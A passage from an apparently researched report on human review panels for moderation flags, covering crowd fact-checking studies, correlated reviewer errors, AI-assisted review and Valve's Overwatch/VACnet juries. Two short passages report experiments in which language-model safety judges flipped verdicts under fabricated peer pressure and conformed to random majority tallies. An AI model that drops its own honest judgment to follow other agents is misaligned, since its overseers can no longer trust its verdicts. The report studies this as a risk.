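In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues tested whether lay raters do better when they see more evidence. They recruited liberal and conservative raters and used 374 articles from both of the earlier studies. One group read each article and judged it. A second group also had to search for evidence and submit a link to the best evidence they found. A third group reviewed links the second group had collected instead of searching themselves.

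Both kinds of research reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives. Individual searching brought raters closest to the journalists, and a panel of 16 or more people who searched predicted another journalist's ratings better than a panel of three journalists did. This test is more demanding than the one in Allen's study, and much fairer, because it scores both panels against the same journalist. Journalists' ratings of the Facebook articles correlated with one another at 0.67 on average, which implies that the combined ratings of three journalists would correlate with a fourth's at about 0.76.

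Searching takes away much of the crowd's price advantage. If each of 16 people searched for five minutes, the panel would spend 80 minutes of work on an article and cost about $12 at Allen's pay rate. Three fact-checkers who each used their full half hour would spend 90 minutes in total. The lay panel might still be worthwhile, since professionals are scarce and more expensive, but checking an article would no longer cost less than a dollar.

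Searching can also mislead people. In five experiments, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked some participants to search online before judging an article (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023). In the first experiment, about 30% of people who weren't asked to search rated false or misleading articles as true, and asking people to search raised that share by 5.7 percentage points. If five reviewers erred independently at those rates, a majority vote would magnify the effect, raising the chance that most of them believed a false article from 16% to 25%.

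In the second experiment, people judged articles before and after searching online. Among those who had correctly rated an article as false or misleading, 17.6% switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had rated it true switched the other way. The effect was concentrated among people whose search results came from low-quality sites.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Aslett's main results concern only false articles, but searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources. If searching raises the ratings of both true and false articles, a crowd can still rank them well. A service can then compensate by requiring a higher score before it treats an article as true, but a panel with a fixed majority rule can't. Having to submit a link may also have made Resnick's raters search more carefully, though Aslett's experiments didn't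 test that.

### Why the results differ

Allen's 0.86 is an AUC and Godel's 63% is a share of articles, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. On the same kind of measure, the comparison is roughly 78% against 63%. Allen's crowds also benefited from a cutoff tuned on part of the data, whereas Godel's simple rules took the most common answer. Godel's best machine-learning models, which could learn how to use the answers, came within two points of a professional.

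*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* found that individuals judge more accurately when they see the whole article instead of only the headline and opening lines. Godel's raters saw full articles and still did worse, so the amount of text can't explain the remaining gap.

Timing could be part of the explanation, because many of the Facebook articles were months or years old and the facts were better established. Age alone didn't make the stories easier for lay readers, though. Aslett's team showed a new group of people the same false articles three to six months after publication. Judging by the reported effects, about 37% of this group believed the articles before searching, compared with about 32% when the articles were new. Age may have made the stories easier for professionals to judge, which would give Allen's study a more reliable reference verdict.

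The choice of articles looks like the best explanation. Godel's team used only articles from sites known for false stories, while 59 of the 207 Facebook articles came from publishers that an independent ratings site classed as at least mostly factual. In preliminary work, Godel's team found that ordinary people are much better at judging news from mainstream sources than from low-quality ones. Allen's raters did almost as well with the publisher hidden, so they may have recognised the easier articles from their headlines alone.

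Chance could also account for some of the difference. With 135 articles, a score of 63% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Resnick and colleagues, who tried to reconcile the two earlier studies, also cite sampling error and scoring, along with the choice of articles, the timing and the information given to raters.

A service should therefore test a panel on stories its own software has flagged before relying on either result. If the software mostly flags stories from dubious sites that look like ordinary news, Godel's figures are probably the better guide.

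### Later work

More recent publications have added little direct evidence about randomly drawn panels. The thesis *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) includes an experiment, first published in 2020, in which crowd workers searched for evidence about politicians' statements. Individual workers often disagreed, but their combined judgements correlated well with those of expert fact-checkers. This supports Resnick's result, though the workers judged short statements rather than articles. The review *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* reaches a favorable conclusion from the overall evidence, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) still cites Allen's study for the claim that a small, balanced crowd can match professionals on contested political news.

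Platforms have meanwhile adopted systems in which users choose which posts to correct. *Trust the crowd* describes how Meta, YouTube and TikTok followed X in introducing or testing systems like Community Notes, where a user's correction appears once a diverse group of users has rated it helpful. Participants more often correct posts by people with opposing views. Allen and colleagues had warned that letting people choose what to rate could make a system more vulnerable to coordinated attacks, which a random draw makes difficult. The accuracy of Community Notes is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a randomly drawn panel would be.

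## Experiments: how often reviewers share errors, and why

A strict voting threshold protects far fewer innocent users when reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.2 than when the errors are independent. Mammogram readings imply a correlation of about that size, even though the radiologists worked alone. Seeing an AI's findings or talking before voting can also make reviewers' votes more similar. Experiments have measured both effects, but few of them show whether the votes became more accurate.

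### Measuring shared errors

To measure error correlation, a service has several reviewers separately judge the same test cases, for which it already knows the correct answers. It then counts how often two reviewers are wrong on the same case. If four of ten reviewers uphold a wrong flag, both reviewers are wrong in 6 of the 45 possible pairs. Averaging this fraction over all the test cases gives the share of cases on which two reviewers are both wrong, which is used in the formula for ρ.

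Two reviewers per case are enough in principle to estimate how often reviewers share errors, but the estimate will be poor. If two reviewers who are each wrong 20% of the time judge 200 wrong flags, they will both be wrong on about 8 of them if their errors are independent and on about 14 if the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.2. Luck often shifts either count by three or four. Having ten people review each case shows much more clearly which cases mislead people.

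Mistakes in the reference verdicts can look like shared errors. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time and err independently, but 5% of the test cases have the wrong reference verdict. Nearly every competent reviewer will be marked wrong on those cases, and the service will measure an error correlation of 0.25 when the real one is zero. It should therefore recheck the reference verdict for any test case that most reviewers appear to get wrong.

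### What agreement scores leave out

Many services measure agreement instead, usually with kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two reviewers.

Two pairs of reviewers can have the same kappa and very different error correlations. In the example below, each pair judges 100 wrong flags and 100 right ones. The table counts their votes on the wrong flags, and their results on the right flags are the same.

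| | Ana and Ben | Cleo and Dev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 81 | 71 |
| Only the first right | 9 | 9 |
| Only the second right | 9 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Accuracy of each reviewer | 90% | 80% |
| Agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa over all 200 cases | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.44 |

Without the reference verdicts, nobody could tell these pairs apart, because both agree equally often. Ana and Ben agree because they are usually right, while Cleo and Dev are right less often but give the same wrong verdict more often.

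Kappa also depends on how many of the flags are right. If Ana and Ben reviewed the flags in the running example, where only one in 112 is right, their kappa would drop from 0.64 to 0.06 even if they judged each kind of flag as well as before. Cleo and Dev's would drop to 0.45. Both figures are close to the pairs' error correlations because almost every vote to uphold a flag in this example is a mistake. But a service can use kappa to estimate error correlation this way only if it already knows that nearly all its flags are wrong, and it still learns almost nothing about how its reviewers judge the flags that are right.

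Kappa is more useful for finding badly written rules. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) demonstrates this on synthetic data in which three reviewers answer questions about 1,528 products. Fleiss' kappa is 0.65 for one question and 0.09 for another, which suggests a problem with the second question.

### Would another panel reach the same verdict?

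A user who loses a case may wonder whether five other reviewers would have decided differently. If a panel has probability P of upholding a particular flag, two separately drawn panels reach the same verdict with probability P² + (1 − P)². This probability depends on how divided the pool of reviewers is about the case.

| Share of the pool that would uphold the flag | Two single reviewers agree | Two 3-of-5 panels agree | Two 4-of-5 panels agree |
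| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 68% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 58% | 73% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 98% | 85% |

Under a simple majority, chance in who is drawn for the panel affects the verdict most when the pool is evenly split. Under a 4-of-5 rule, chance matters most when about 70% of the pool supports suspension. Flags that most reviewers would dismiss then get almost the same verdict every time, but whether some violators are suspended will depend on who is on the panel.

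Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested whether the same jury judges similar cases in the same way. Jurors discussed cases online under pseudonyms. The researchers later reconvened the same jurors for a similar case under new pseudonyms, so the jurors didn't realise they had deliberated together before.

The experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. Juries that deliberated were consistent about 63% of the time. "Nominal" groups, which the researchers formed by combining individual votes without deliberation, were consistent about 46% of the time. Juries were as consistent as individuals, although Hu and colleagues had expected early remarks to lead the same jury to different decisions on different occasions.

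The 46% match rate is only weak evidence against secret voting, even though coin tosses would have matched about half the time if the verdicts were yes or no. The table shows that a rate this low is expected when cases split people evenly, and most flags in the running example don't. The cases in each pair were also similar rather than identical, so some changes of verdict may have been reasonable.

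The experiment reconvened the same people, which kept their opinions constant, so it also can't show how much verdicts would depend on who was drawn in a service that draws a new panel for every case. Nor does the juries' consistency show that they were accurate, because it came partly from discussion strengthening whatever opinion the majority held at the start.

Changing the judge does seem to affect decisions in real courts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) matched similar past cases and compared their outcomes. Most judges made the same decision in 60–80% of their own matched cases. When the matched cases came from different judges, the decisions agreed about 50% of the time, and never much above 60%.

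### How much pooling gains when the answer is known

The mammogram data from the section on independent errors give a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between reviewers' errors. Wolf and colleagues had an average of 92 separate readings of each mammogram. In the beta-binomial model, a ρ of 0.20 reproduces the gain in sensitivity that panels of five achieved, and 0.23 reproduces their reduction in false alarms. Both estimates assume that errors are equally correlated for women with and without cancer, and that the panel can alternate between neighbouring thresholds.

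The gains levelled off at about nine radiologists, which fits a correlation of that size. Even so, the randomly drawn groups did better on average than the best radiologist in each group.

Studies of face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, give some idea of which errors pooling answers removes. People typically get 60–90% of these decisions right in laboratory tests. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) cites earlier work in which combining different people's answers improved performance by around 20%, and by 11–26% when the people pictured wore surgical masks.

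In the paper's own first experiment, 113 people judged the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session. Averaging one person's three answers improved accuracy, but averaging the answers of three different people improved it more. Repeating the question cancels some of a person's careless slips. Asking different people also cancels habits peculiar to one of them, such as relying too much on hairstyle. Neither method helps with a pair of photographs that almost everyone misjudges.

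Slips seem to be common. Carragher and Hancock describe an earlier study in which people judged 200 pairs on three consecutive days. They were right about 90% of the time each day, but right on all three days for only 75–80% of the pairs. That figure would have been 90% if they had made the same mistakes every day and 73% if their mistakes had been unrelated. A service with too few reviewers could therefore benefit from showing a case to the same person twice. Waiting longer between viewings may not help, since spreading the three tests over three weeks brought no extra benefit.

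Doctors' diagnoses also improve with pooling. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) combined doctors' separate lists of possible diagnoses for online cases. Even groups of two were more accurate than individual doctors, accuracy rose with groups of up to nine, and groups of nonspecialists were more accurate than individual specialists. Pooling is easier here than in a vote on a flag, because doctors who are wrong may name different diseases, which splits the support for wrong answers, while reviewers who are wrong about a flag all vote the same way.

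### Where pooling fails

Pooling judgments can do worse than relying on the best member of the group. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) examined when this happens, using more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, a group can beat its best member only if the doctors are similarly accurate. If their accuracy differs too much, it is better to follow the best doctor. This held for different group sizes and for both rules tested, majority voting and adopting the most confident doctor's diagnosis.

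A majority vote can be less accurate than the best reviewer when the others are much weaker. Three independent reviewers who are right 80%, 75% and 70% of the time reach 84.5% by majority vote, more than the best of them. If they are right 95%, 65% and 65% of the time, the majority reaches 85.5%. That is about ten points above their average accuracy but nearly ten points below the best reviewer's, because the two weaker reviewers can outvote the strong one.

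This matters less for a random draw than it may seem, because a service that draws reviewers at random usually doesn't know which of them is best. The fair comparison is with a single randomly drawn reviewer, whom both panels easily beat. Once the service has reliable records of its reviewers' accuracy, it should use those records to weight votes or to choose who enters the pool.

Confidence is a poor substitute for such records. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, simulated groups of three to nine family doctors. Groups that counted every doctor's diagnosis equally were substantially more accurate than the average doctor. Choosing the most confident doctor's diagnosis improved accuracy only marginally, and choosing the most senior doctor's reduced it.

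Pooling also fails on cases that most experts get wrong. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* calls these cases "wicked" and the ones most experts get right "kind". When an expert diagnosed the same case on two occasions and gave conflicting answers, choosing the more confident answer improved accuracy on kind cases and reduced it on wicked ones. Experts were less confident on cases where they disagreed more with each other, whether or not the majority was right. So a confident, nearly unanimous panel may be right or may have been misled, and its members' confidence can't be used to tell which.

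### Seeing the AI's findings

Reviewers who see the same AI findings may vote alike because of them. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) measured this with AI-generated video adverts. Reviewers checked each scene for several kinds of fault, above all whether the product matched its catalogue photos. An AI had already listed possible faults, and the reviewer had to accept or reject each one. Accepting one automatically added it to the reviewer's answer.

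Two reviewers later judged 60 of the adverts with the AI's findings hidden. One was new to the adverts, and the other had reviewed them two weeks earlier with the findings shown.

| | AI findings shown | AI findings hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenes with the product marked wrong | 58% | 26% |
| Same measure, the reviewer who worked both ways | 57% | 19% |
| Median time per review | 4.1 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
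| Cost per review at $20 an hour | $1.40 | $1.00 |

The top row compares the majority of the original reviewers with the average of the two later ones. The 31-point gap has a 95% interval of 24 to 39.

Seeing the AI's findings also made reviewers more likely to mark the same faults. In scenes that several people reviewed with the findings shown, 26 of the 29 product faults the AI had missed were marked by only one person, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged.

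Fatigue explains some of the gap, but not most of it. With findings hidden, the reviewer who worked both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts and 12% in the last 20, and the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The same reviewer had earlier marked 61% and 59% of scenes in those sets with findings shown, so the gap was already 36 points in the first 20 adverts.

It is harder to say which condition produced better judgements, because the adverts had no reference verdicts. The AI's record on 120 other scenes allows a rough guess. People had labelled those scenes without seeing the AI's output and found 29 product faults. The published figures imply that the AI flagged about 90% of the faulty scenes and a third of the clean ones. If it erred at the same rates in the main study, where it flagged 70% of scenes, then about 65% of all scenes in that study had a real fault.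 In that case, the AI's findings mostly helped people notice real problems, and reviewers who didn't see the findings missed more than half of those problems.

That estimate is uncertain because the labelled scenes came from other adverts and the labellers may also have missed faults. But the reviewers didn't accept every flag. They rejected 153 of the AI's 187 pronunciation flags, and no other kind of fault showed a gap like the one for products.

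Even a modest pull towards the AI's view would lead a panel to suspend many more innocent users. Suppose that seeing the AI's reasons raises the share of wrong flags a reviewer upholds from 20% to 30%. In the running example, a 4-of-5 panel would then suspend 308 innocent users instead of 67, even if its members' errors stayed independent.

In an analogous experiment with language models, *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six models judge harmless items after reading a message in which six made-up peers called each item unsafe. The models' average false-alarm rate was 87.5%, compared with 56.5% when the made-up peers abstained. The rate for a majority vote rose from 43% to 100%. People may respond quite differently, but in any panel whose members are each wrong 87.5% of the time, the majority would nearly always be wrong, even if the members'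 errors were independent.

A service that measures ρ on a plain test screen could therefore miss the problem entirely. It should test reviewers with the same risk scores, summaries and highlighted passages they will see in real cases. Yang and colleagues suggest a suitable design for a similar problem, which arises when reviewers can see earlier reviewers' decisions. The design shows those decisions to one group, hides them from another, and compares the results.

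Hiding the AI's findings is the obvious remedy, and in the advert study it halved the number of product marks and cut review time by more than a minute. But it may also make reviewers miss more, because correct flags are rare in the running example and, as *It's Not a Tumor* notes, even experts routinely miss rare targets such as weapons in baggage scans. To reduce such misses, the paper proposes averaging the separate estimates of two people who don't interact.

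A service can also let people judge first and combine their votes with the AI's score afterwards. In the face-matching research that Carragher and Hancock review, combining separate human and algorithmic decisions improved accuracy, but people who worked directly with a highly accurate algorithm often made worse decisions than they could have. Panels can still help when their members see a computer's advice. Blanchard and colleagues found that pooling family doctors' diagnoses worked better when the doctors also had a decision support system.

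### Talking before voting

Discussion lets one reviewer point out something the others missed, but it can also make everyone follow the initial majority. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reports that deliberation tends to move groups towards a more extreme position. This also happened to the juries in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

Discussion that enlarges the initial majority doesn't change the verdict under a simple majority rule, but it can remove the protection that a stricter threshold was meant to give. If discussion turns every 3–2 vote into a unanimous one, a 4-of-5 panel upholds every flag that a 3-of-5 panel would. In the running example, it then suspends 579 innocent users instead of 67 if errors are independent, and 1,281 instead of 474 at ρ = 0.2.

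A service that lets reviewers talk should record their votes before they do and apply the threshold to those votes. If it counts votes taken after the discussion, a 5–0 result may contain no more evidence than the 3–2 split it started from. In real discussions, though, some minorities will hold their position, and some will persuade the majority.

Even seeing a tally could have this effect. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion (2026)*, language models judged cases, saw what looked like other judges' verdicts, and then judged again. Software had generated those verdicts at random, yet 89.5% of the models' changes of mind were toward the majority. This is another analogy from machines, but hiding the running vote count from human reviewers has no downside.

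Evidence on whether discussion makes decisions more accurate is mixed. People match faces more accurately in pairs than alone, but Carragher and Hancock report similar gains from combining the answers of two people who never meet. That favours separate votes, which are also quicker to arrange.

Teams of forensic examiners outperformed examiners working alone in an international test of 20 difficult face comparisons, which Towler, Dunn and colleagues analysed in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023). The 19 laboratories, each answering as a team of two to seven people, scored 97.4%, compared with 91.0% for individual examiners. These scores are AUCs, not percentages of correct answers. The researchers don't know how the teams reached their answers or what tools they used, so the advantage may have come from discussion or just from having several opinions.

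Secret voting therefore reduced consistency in Hu and colleagues' experiment (46% against 63%), but it does not clearly reduce accuracy. It is the safer choice for a service that relies on a strict threshold.

### Mixing different kinds of reviewers

Reviewers with different training may make mistakes on different cases. Towler and colleagues compared forensic examiners with "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces, and with face-recognition software. All three were about equally accurate on 20 face comparisons (91.0%, 88.0% and 87.6% respectively), while novices scored 76.2%.

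Their errors differed, however. Super-recognisers worked quickly, tended to say that two photographs showed the same person, and were sometimes extremely confident when that was wrong. Examiners worked slowly and never made that mistake with high confidence. The software judged the similarity of faces differently from both. Towler and colleagues conclude that statistically combining the scores of different kinds of expert is the most promising way to improve accuracy. These groups are similarly accurate, so they also meet Kurvers and colleagues' condition. Adding novices for variety would be riskier.

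In medicine too, a study found that adding an AI model to a group of people, or a person to a group of AI models, noticeably improved diagnoses, and that groups with several of each did best. The study, described by the science news service idw, analysed more than 40,000 human and machine diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes the improvement to AI and people making different mistakes.

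A service can't get the same benefit by giving its screening system a vote on its own flags. The system has already flagged every case that reaches the panel, so it would vote to uphold them all, including the 9,999 wrong ones in the running example. A different model could help, but only if it makes different mistakes, and choosing one from another provider doesn't guarantee that. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of language models from different providers were about as correlated as those of models from the same provider.

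When reviewers belong to groups with opposing interests, a pool dominated by one group can produce shared errors. Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging*, studied user juries on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where more than 155,500 jurors cast over 6.2 million votes on more than 630,000 cases in twenty months. They found that jurors favoured their own group, and that larger panels might not fix this. About 80% of the jurors were buyers. If panels were drawn at random from such a pool, buyers would hold a majority on 94% of panels of five and 99% of panels of eleven. Kwan and colleagues suggest changing how the site allocates cases to jurors rather than enlarging panels.

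Changing a panel's makeup can change its verdicts. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built software that predicts how each person in a dataset would label a comment, then lets a moderator choose what kinds of people sit on a simulated jury. Practitioners who tried it chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the classifications. The result doesn't show which jury was right, so accuracy could have risen or fallen by up to 14 percentage points, depending on how many of the changes were corrections.

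## Systems in use: player juries in online games

Valve and Riot Games have both run player juries on a large scale. In Valve's shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, players watched replays and voted on whether other players had cheated. In Riot's League of Legends, players voted on whether others had been abusive or had lost matches on purpose. Both companies published success rates, but these mostly measure how often one part of a system agreed with another, so they are weak evidence of the juries' accuracy.

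### How a Counter-Strike jury worked

Valve began testing its jury system, Overwatch, in 2013. A case went through five steps:

1. Players reported someone. According to Quarter to Three's *CS:GO getting community moderation with Overwatch Investigators*, a case opened once enough complaints had arrived, or when they suddenly spiked.
2. Software sent a recording of one of the suspect's matches to a group of "investigators". Valve picked these from volunteers by their wins, hours played, skill, account age and the number of reports against them, as PCGamesN's *Counter-Strike* explained. The minimum was later 350 hours of play and more than 100 competitive wins.
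3. Each investigator watched eight rounds, which took roughly ten minutes. The replay followed the suspect's own view, replaced every player's name with a generic one and left out the chat.
4. The investigator considered four charges, which Counter-Strike Wiki's *Overwatch* lists as aim assistance, vision assistance (such as seeing through walls), other cheating software, and griefing, which means sabotaging one's own team. The choices for each were "Insufficient Evidence" and "Evident Beyond a Reasonable Doubt".
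5. If the combined votes were overwhelming, Valve banned the suspect, permanently for cheating and temporarily for griefing. It threw out inconclusive cases.

Some cases were hidden tests. Valve took a replay that investigators had already judged and made the suspect a different player who had few or no complaints. The votes had no effect on that player but helped Valve evaluate the investigators. During the trial, Valve added matches played by professionals, who are good enough to look like they are cheating. Investigators dismissed every test case.

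This is the nearest thing to a published specificity for Overwatch, but how strong the evidence is depends on the number of tests. If there were 100 tests and investigators dismissed all of them, the true rate of wrongful convictions could still be as high as 3%, or about 300 innocent users convicted in the running example. The tests also used only players presumed to be innocent, so they couldn't measure how many cheaters the juries missed.

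Investigators earned a higher score by siding with the majority, and those with higher scores had more weight in later votes.

### What the 99.8% threshold means

Valve required about 99.8% confidence for a conviction. *Anti Cheat Deep Dive*, Edgegap's account of a 2018 talk by the Valve programmer John McDonald, explains that a Naive Bayes model calculated this confidence from the investigators' votes. Most convictions reached around 99.999%. The 99.8% figure is sometimes mistaken for the share of investigators who must vote guilty, but a jury would then need 500 members before it could convict over a single dissent.

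A Naive Bayes model multiplies the odds of guilt by a likelihood ratio for each vote, as in the earlier calculation of the best threshold. If jurors are right 80% of the time and the odds start even, five unanimous guilty votes give 99.9% confidence in guilt. If only one suspect in five is guilty, reaching the same confidence takes six. A few jurors can therefore be enough, and the model doesn't need a fixed panel size.

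The model is "naive" because it treats the votes as independent. If errors have a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier beta-binomial example, the calculated confidence is still 99.9%, but the true confidence is 97.7%. About one such conviction in 43 is then wrong, instead of one in 1,000. Reaching a true confidence of 99.8% would take 17 unanimous votes. Unless Valve corrected for shared errors, its 99.999% figure was probably too high.

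### When software began choosing the cases

In 2017, Valve began sending Overwatch juries cases chosen by VACnet, a neural network that looks for players whose aim suggests they are using cheating software. For each shot, VACnet receives data on the weapon, the result, the distance, and how the player's aim moved from half a second before the shot to a quarter of a second after. It takes 140 shots from eight rounds and estimates how likely a jury is to convict. Valve ran it on about 600,000 matches a day, using about 1,700 processors.

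Players also kept submitting reports. In PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*, McDonald says that investigators convicted 15–30% of the suspects other players reported and 80–95% of those VACnet submitted. When Valve quietly extended VACnet to a two-against-two mode, the conviction rate in that mode was 99% for a while.

The gain in efficiency was large. At a conviction rate of 20%, juries have to judge five cases to ban one player, and at 90% they have to judge only 1.1. But a conviction rate is not an accuracy rate, because it depends on how many suspects are guilty as well as on how well the jury judges them. Two very different systems could both convict 87% of suspects:

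| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspects who really cheated | 97% | 60% |
| Cheaters convicted | 90% | 99% |
| Innocent suspects convicted | 0% | 70% |
| Overall conviction rate | 87% | 87% |
| Innocent people among those convicted | 0% | 32% |

Overwatch's record shows how much the choice of cases matters. In the 2013 trial, investigators found evidence of disruptive behaviour in 90% of cases against heavily reported players. The later figure of 15–30% for player reports may reflect weaker accusations rather than worse juries.

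Overwatch was probably much closer to System A. Investigators sometimes convicted only 15% of the players whom other players had reported, so they presumably convicted no more than 15% of the innocent ones. If they treated VACnet's innocent suspects the same way, at least 76% of VACnet's suspects were cheaters, and at most about 4% of the suspects they convicted were innocent.

The weak point in that calculation is that VACnet flagged innocent players because they shot like people whom juries convict. Juries may therefore have been much more likely to convict them than other innocent players.

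### Why the success rate is circular

Valve trained VACnet on the investigators' past verdicts. McDonald describes its task as answering "what is the likelihood you would get a conviction?" A high conviction rate shows that VACnet predicts juries well, but not that the juries are right, because a VACnet that predicted verdicts perfectly would repeat the juries' mistakes and still have a 100% conviction rate.

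Suppose most investigators mistake an unusual but legitimate way of aiming for cheating software and convict the players who use it. Valve trains VACnet on those verdicts, so VACnet flags more players who aim that way, and investigators convict them too. An investigator who recognises the technique votes against the majority, and their votes count for less in later cases. The conviction rate and agreement among investigators both rise, even though Valve is banning more innocent players.

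McDonald presents the same loop as a strength, and it does have a real benefit, because jurors notice new cheats and VACnet learns them at the next retraining, which takes about six hours. According to the abstract of the talk, *Robocalypse Now* (McDonald, 2018), certain types of cheating fell by a factor of one hundred. This would be strong evidence if Valve measured the fall without relying on VACnet or the juries.

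FastML's *How to solve the cheaters problem in Counter Strike* argues that a standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" leads to few wrongful convictions but lets many cheaters go, especially those who switch their cheating software on and off. A network trained on such verdicts may learn to detect only blatant cheating. FastML suggests asking investigators for a percentage instead of a yes or no, so that the training data would include their uncertainty.

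Two later studies confirm that the lack of a ban is poor evidence that a player isn't cheating. *AntiCheatPT* (2025) compared bans by Valve's anti-cheat system with a manual review of Counter-Strike 2 replays. In a sample of 50 from matches with at least one banned player, the bans had a precision of 92.6% but a sensitivity of only 24.7%, so about three quarters of the players the reviewers considered cheaters had no ban. The reviewers may also have missed some cheaters, because they relied on replays and gave players the benefit of the doubt.

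In *Identify As A Human Does* (2024), three experts re-examined 60 apparent false alarms from a new cheat detector. They suspected 12 players of using cheating software and another 15 of letting a better player use their account. The platform confirmed all 12 software cases and banned the players, so at least one in five of the 60 flags was correct.

To check verdicts without circular reasoning, a service needs evidence that reviewers and the screening system haven't already used, such as cheating software found on a suspect's computer. It should also check a random sample of dismissed cases, since checking only convictions wouldn't find the violations reviewers missed.

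### A program on the jury

Some Overwatch votes came from software. A young programmer known as 2Eggs built HestiaNet, a program that analysed replays and voted through his account. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI* gives HestiaNet's record as 14,515 bans in 14,782 cases over two years, or 98.2%. At ten minutes of replay per case, a person would have needed almost three and a half hours every day to review that many.

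Rock Paper Shotgun found the figure puzzling because the program seemed to have voted guilty every time. Dot Esports' *HestiaNet, an AI built by a CS:GO player* explains the figure, which covers only cases that HestiaNet "positively reviewed", meaning those in which it voted to convict. The figure therefore omits any cheaters the program did not vote to convict.

The 98.2% is also partly circular, because 2Eggs trained the program on earlier successful reports and its own vote helped decide the cases he scored it on. Many of the other suspects were probably easy to convict too, since voting guilty on every case from VACnet would have matched the verdict 80–95% of the time. HestiaNet seems to have done better than that, but it was predicting Valve's bans, which may not be the same as recognising cheaters.

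One program with one vote per case need not harm a jury, and it may judge better than an average player. Several accounts running the same program are a danger because they cast identical votes. Suppose a service needs 4 of 5 votes to suspend someone, and every voter, human or not, is right 80% of the time. In the running example, a panel of five independent people suspends 67 innocent users. The panel suspends 208 if two of the voters are copies of one program, and 720 if three are. Naive Bayes, like the vote count, would treat three identical votes as three separate pieces of evidence.

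Valve could have encouraged players to automate their reviews by giving investigators experience points for reviewing, which it did from 2015. Scoring investigators by agreement with the majority would give extra weight to a program good at predicting the majority. Even a single copy of a program like HestiaNet adds less than an independent vote if it learned from the same verdicts as VACnet, because its vote partly repeats VACnet's flag.

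A service can't assume that the number of accounts that voted equals the number of people who judged the case. In Wagner's model of volunteer juries, each vote counts as a separate judgement. A service could look for accounts that make identical mistakes on test cases, or that vote sooner than anyone could have watched the replay.

### From verdicts to training labels

Valve removed Overwatch from Global Offensive in March 2023 without mentioning it in the patch notes. Counter-Strike 2 replaced the game that September, and Overwatch returned to the new game in April 2024 for trusted players (Bhatti, 2024, *Players hopeful after Valve adds Overwatch to expose CS2 cheaters*).

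Meanwhile, automatic decisions had become more important. VAC Live, which Edgegap describes as the third generation of VACnet, can cancel a match as soon as it detects a cheater. Automatic bans avoid the delay of a jury, but a single fault can affect many innocent players at once. In January 2026, Valve reversed some mistaken bans, according to PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026).

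In August 2026, Valve began testing a system in which a limited number of players judge suspicious moments to provide training data for VACnet (Понікарчик, 2026, *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2*). Their verdicts do not directly affect the suspect.

The test runs on a web page and uses clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Championat's *Valve запустила бета-версию нового «Патруля» в CS 2 на базе VACNet*, citing a player who had examined the game's files, reports that an "X-ray" view lets reviewers see other players through walls. Reviewers answer four questions: whether the player used aim assistance, a wallhack or movement scripts, or was a bot. PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026) adds that the system itself selects the scenes it rates as suspicious.

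A reviewer can watch 40 to 60 of these clips in the time one Overwatch replay took, so Valve can get many more labels, or several opinions on each clip. But a short clip may not show a player's skill suddenly changing when the cheating software is off. Reviewers who know the system chose the clip because it looked suspicious may also be more inclined to agree with the system, as the advert reviewers were when they saw an AI's findings.

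A single wrong label does much less harm under the new arrangement, since nobody loses an account because of it. Occasional errors also tend to cancel out when VACnet learns from thousands of clips. But if most reviewers mislabel the same kind of innocent play, VACnet can learn that mistake and apply it in every match it screens.

Cheating seems to have become harder since the test began. On 12 October, *Читеры в панике* (Antipov, 2026) reported that sellers of cheating software were telling customers to avoid Premier, the game's main ranked mode, after Valve strengthened its anti-cheat system. In December, GRYOnline.pl's *W co trzecim meczu był „jawny oszust”, teraz zniknęli niemal całkowicie* reported that obvious cheaters, previously present in one match in three, had almost disappeared. Better labels may have helped, but so may other changes to the software. Subtle cheaters are also harder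 to count.

### Larger juries at Xbox and League of Legends

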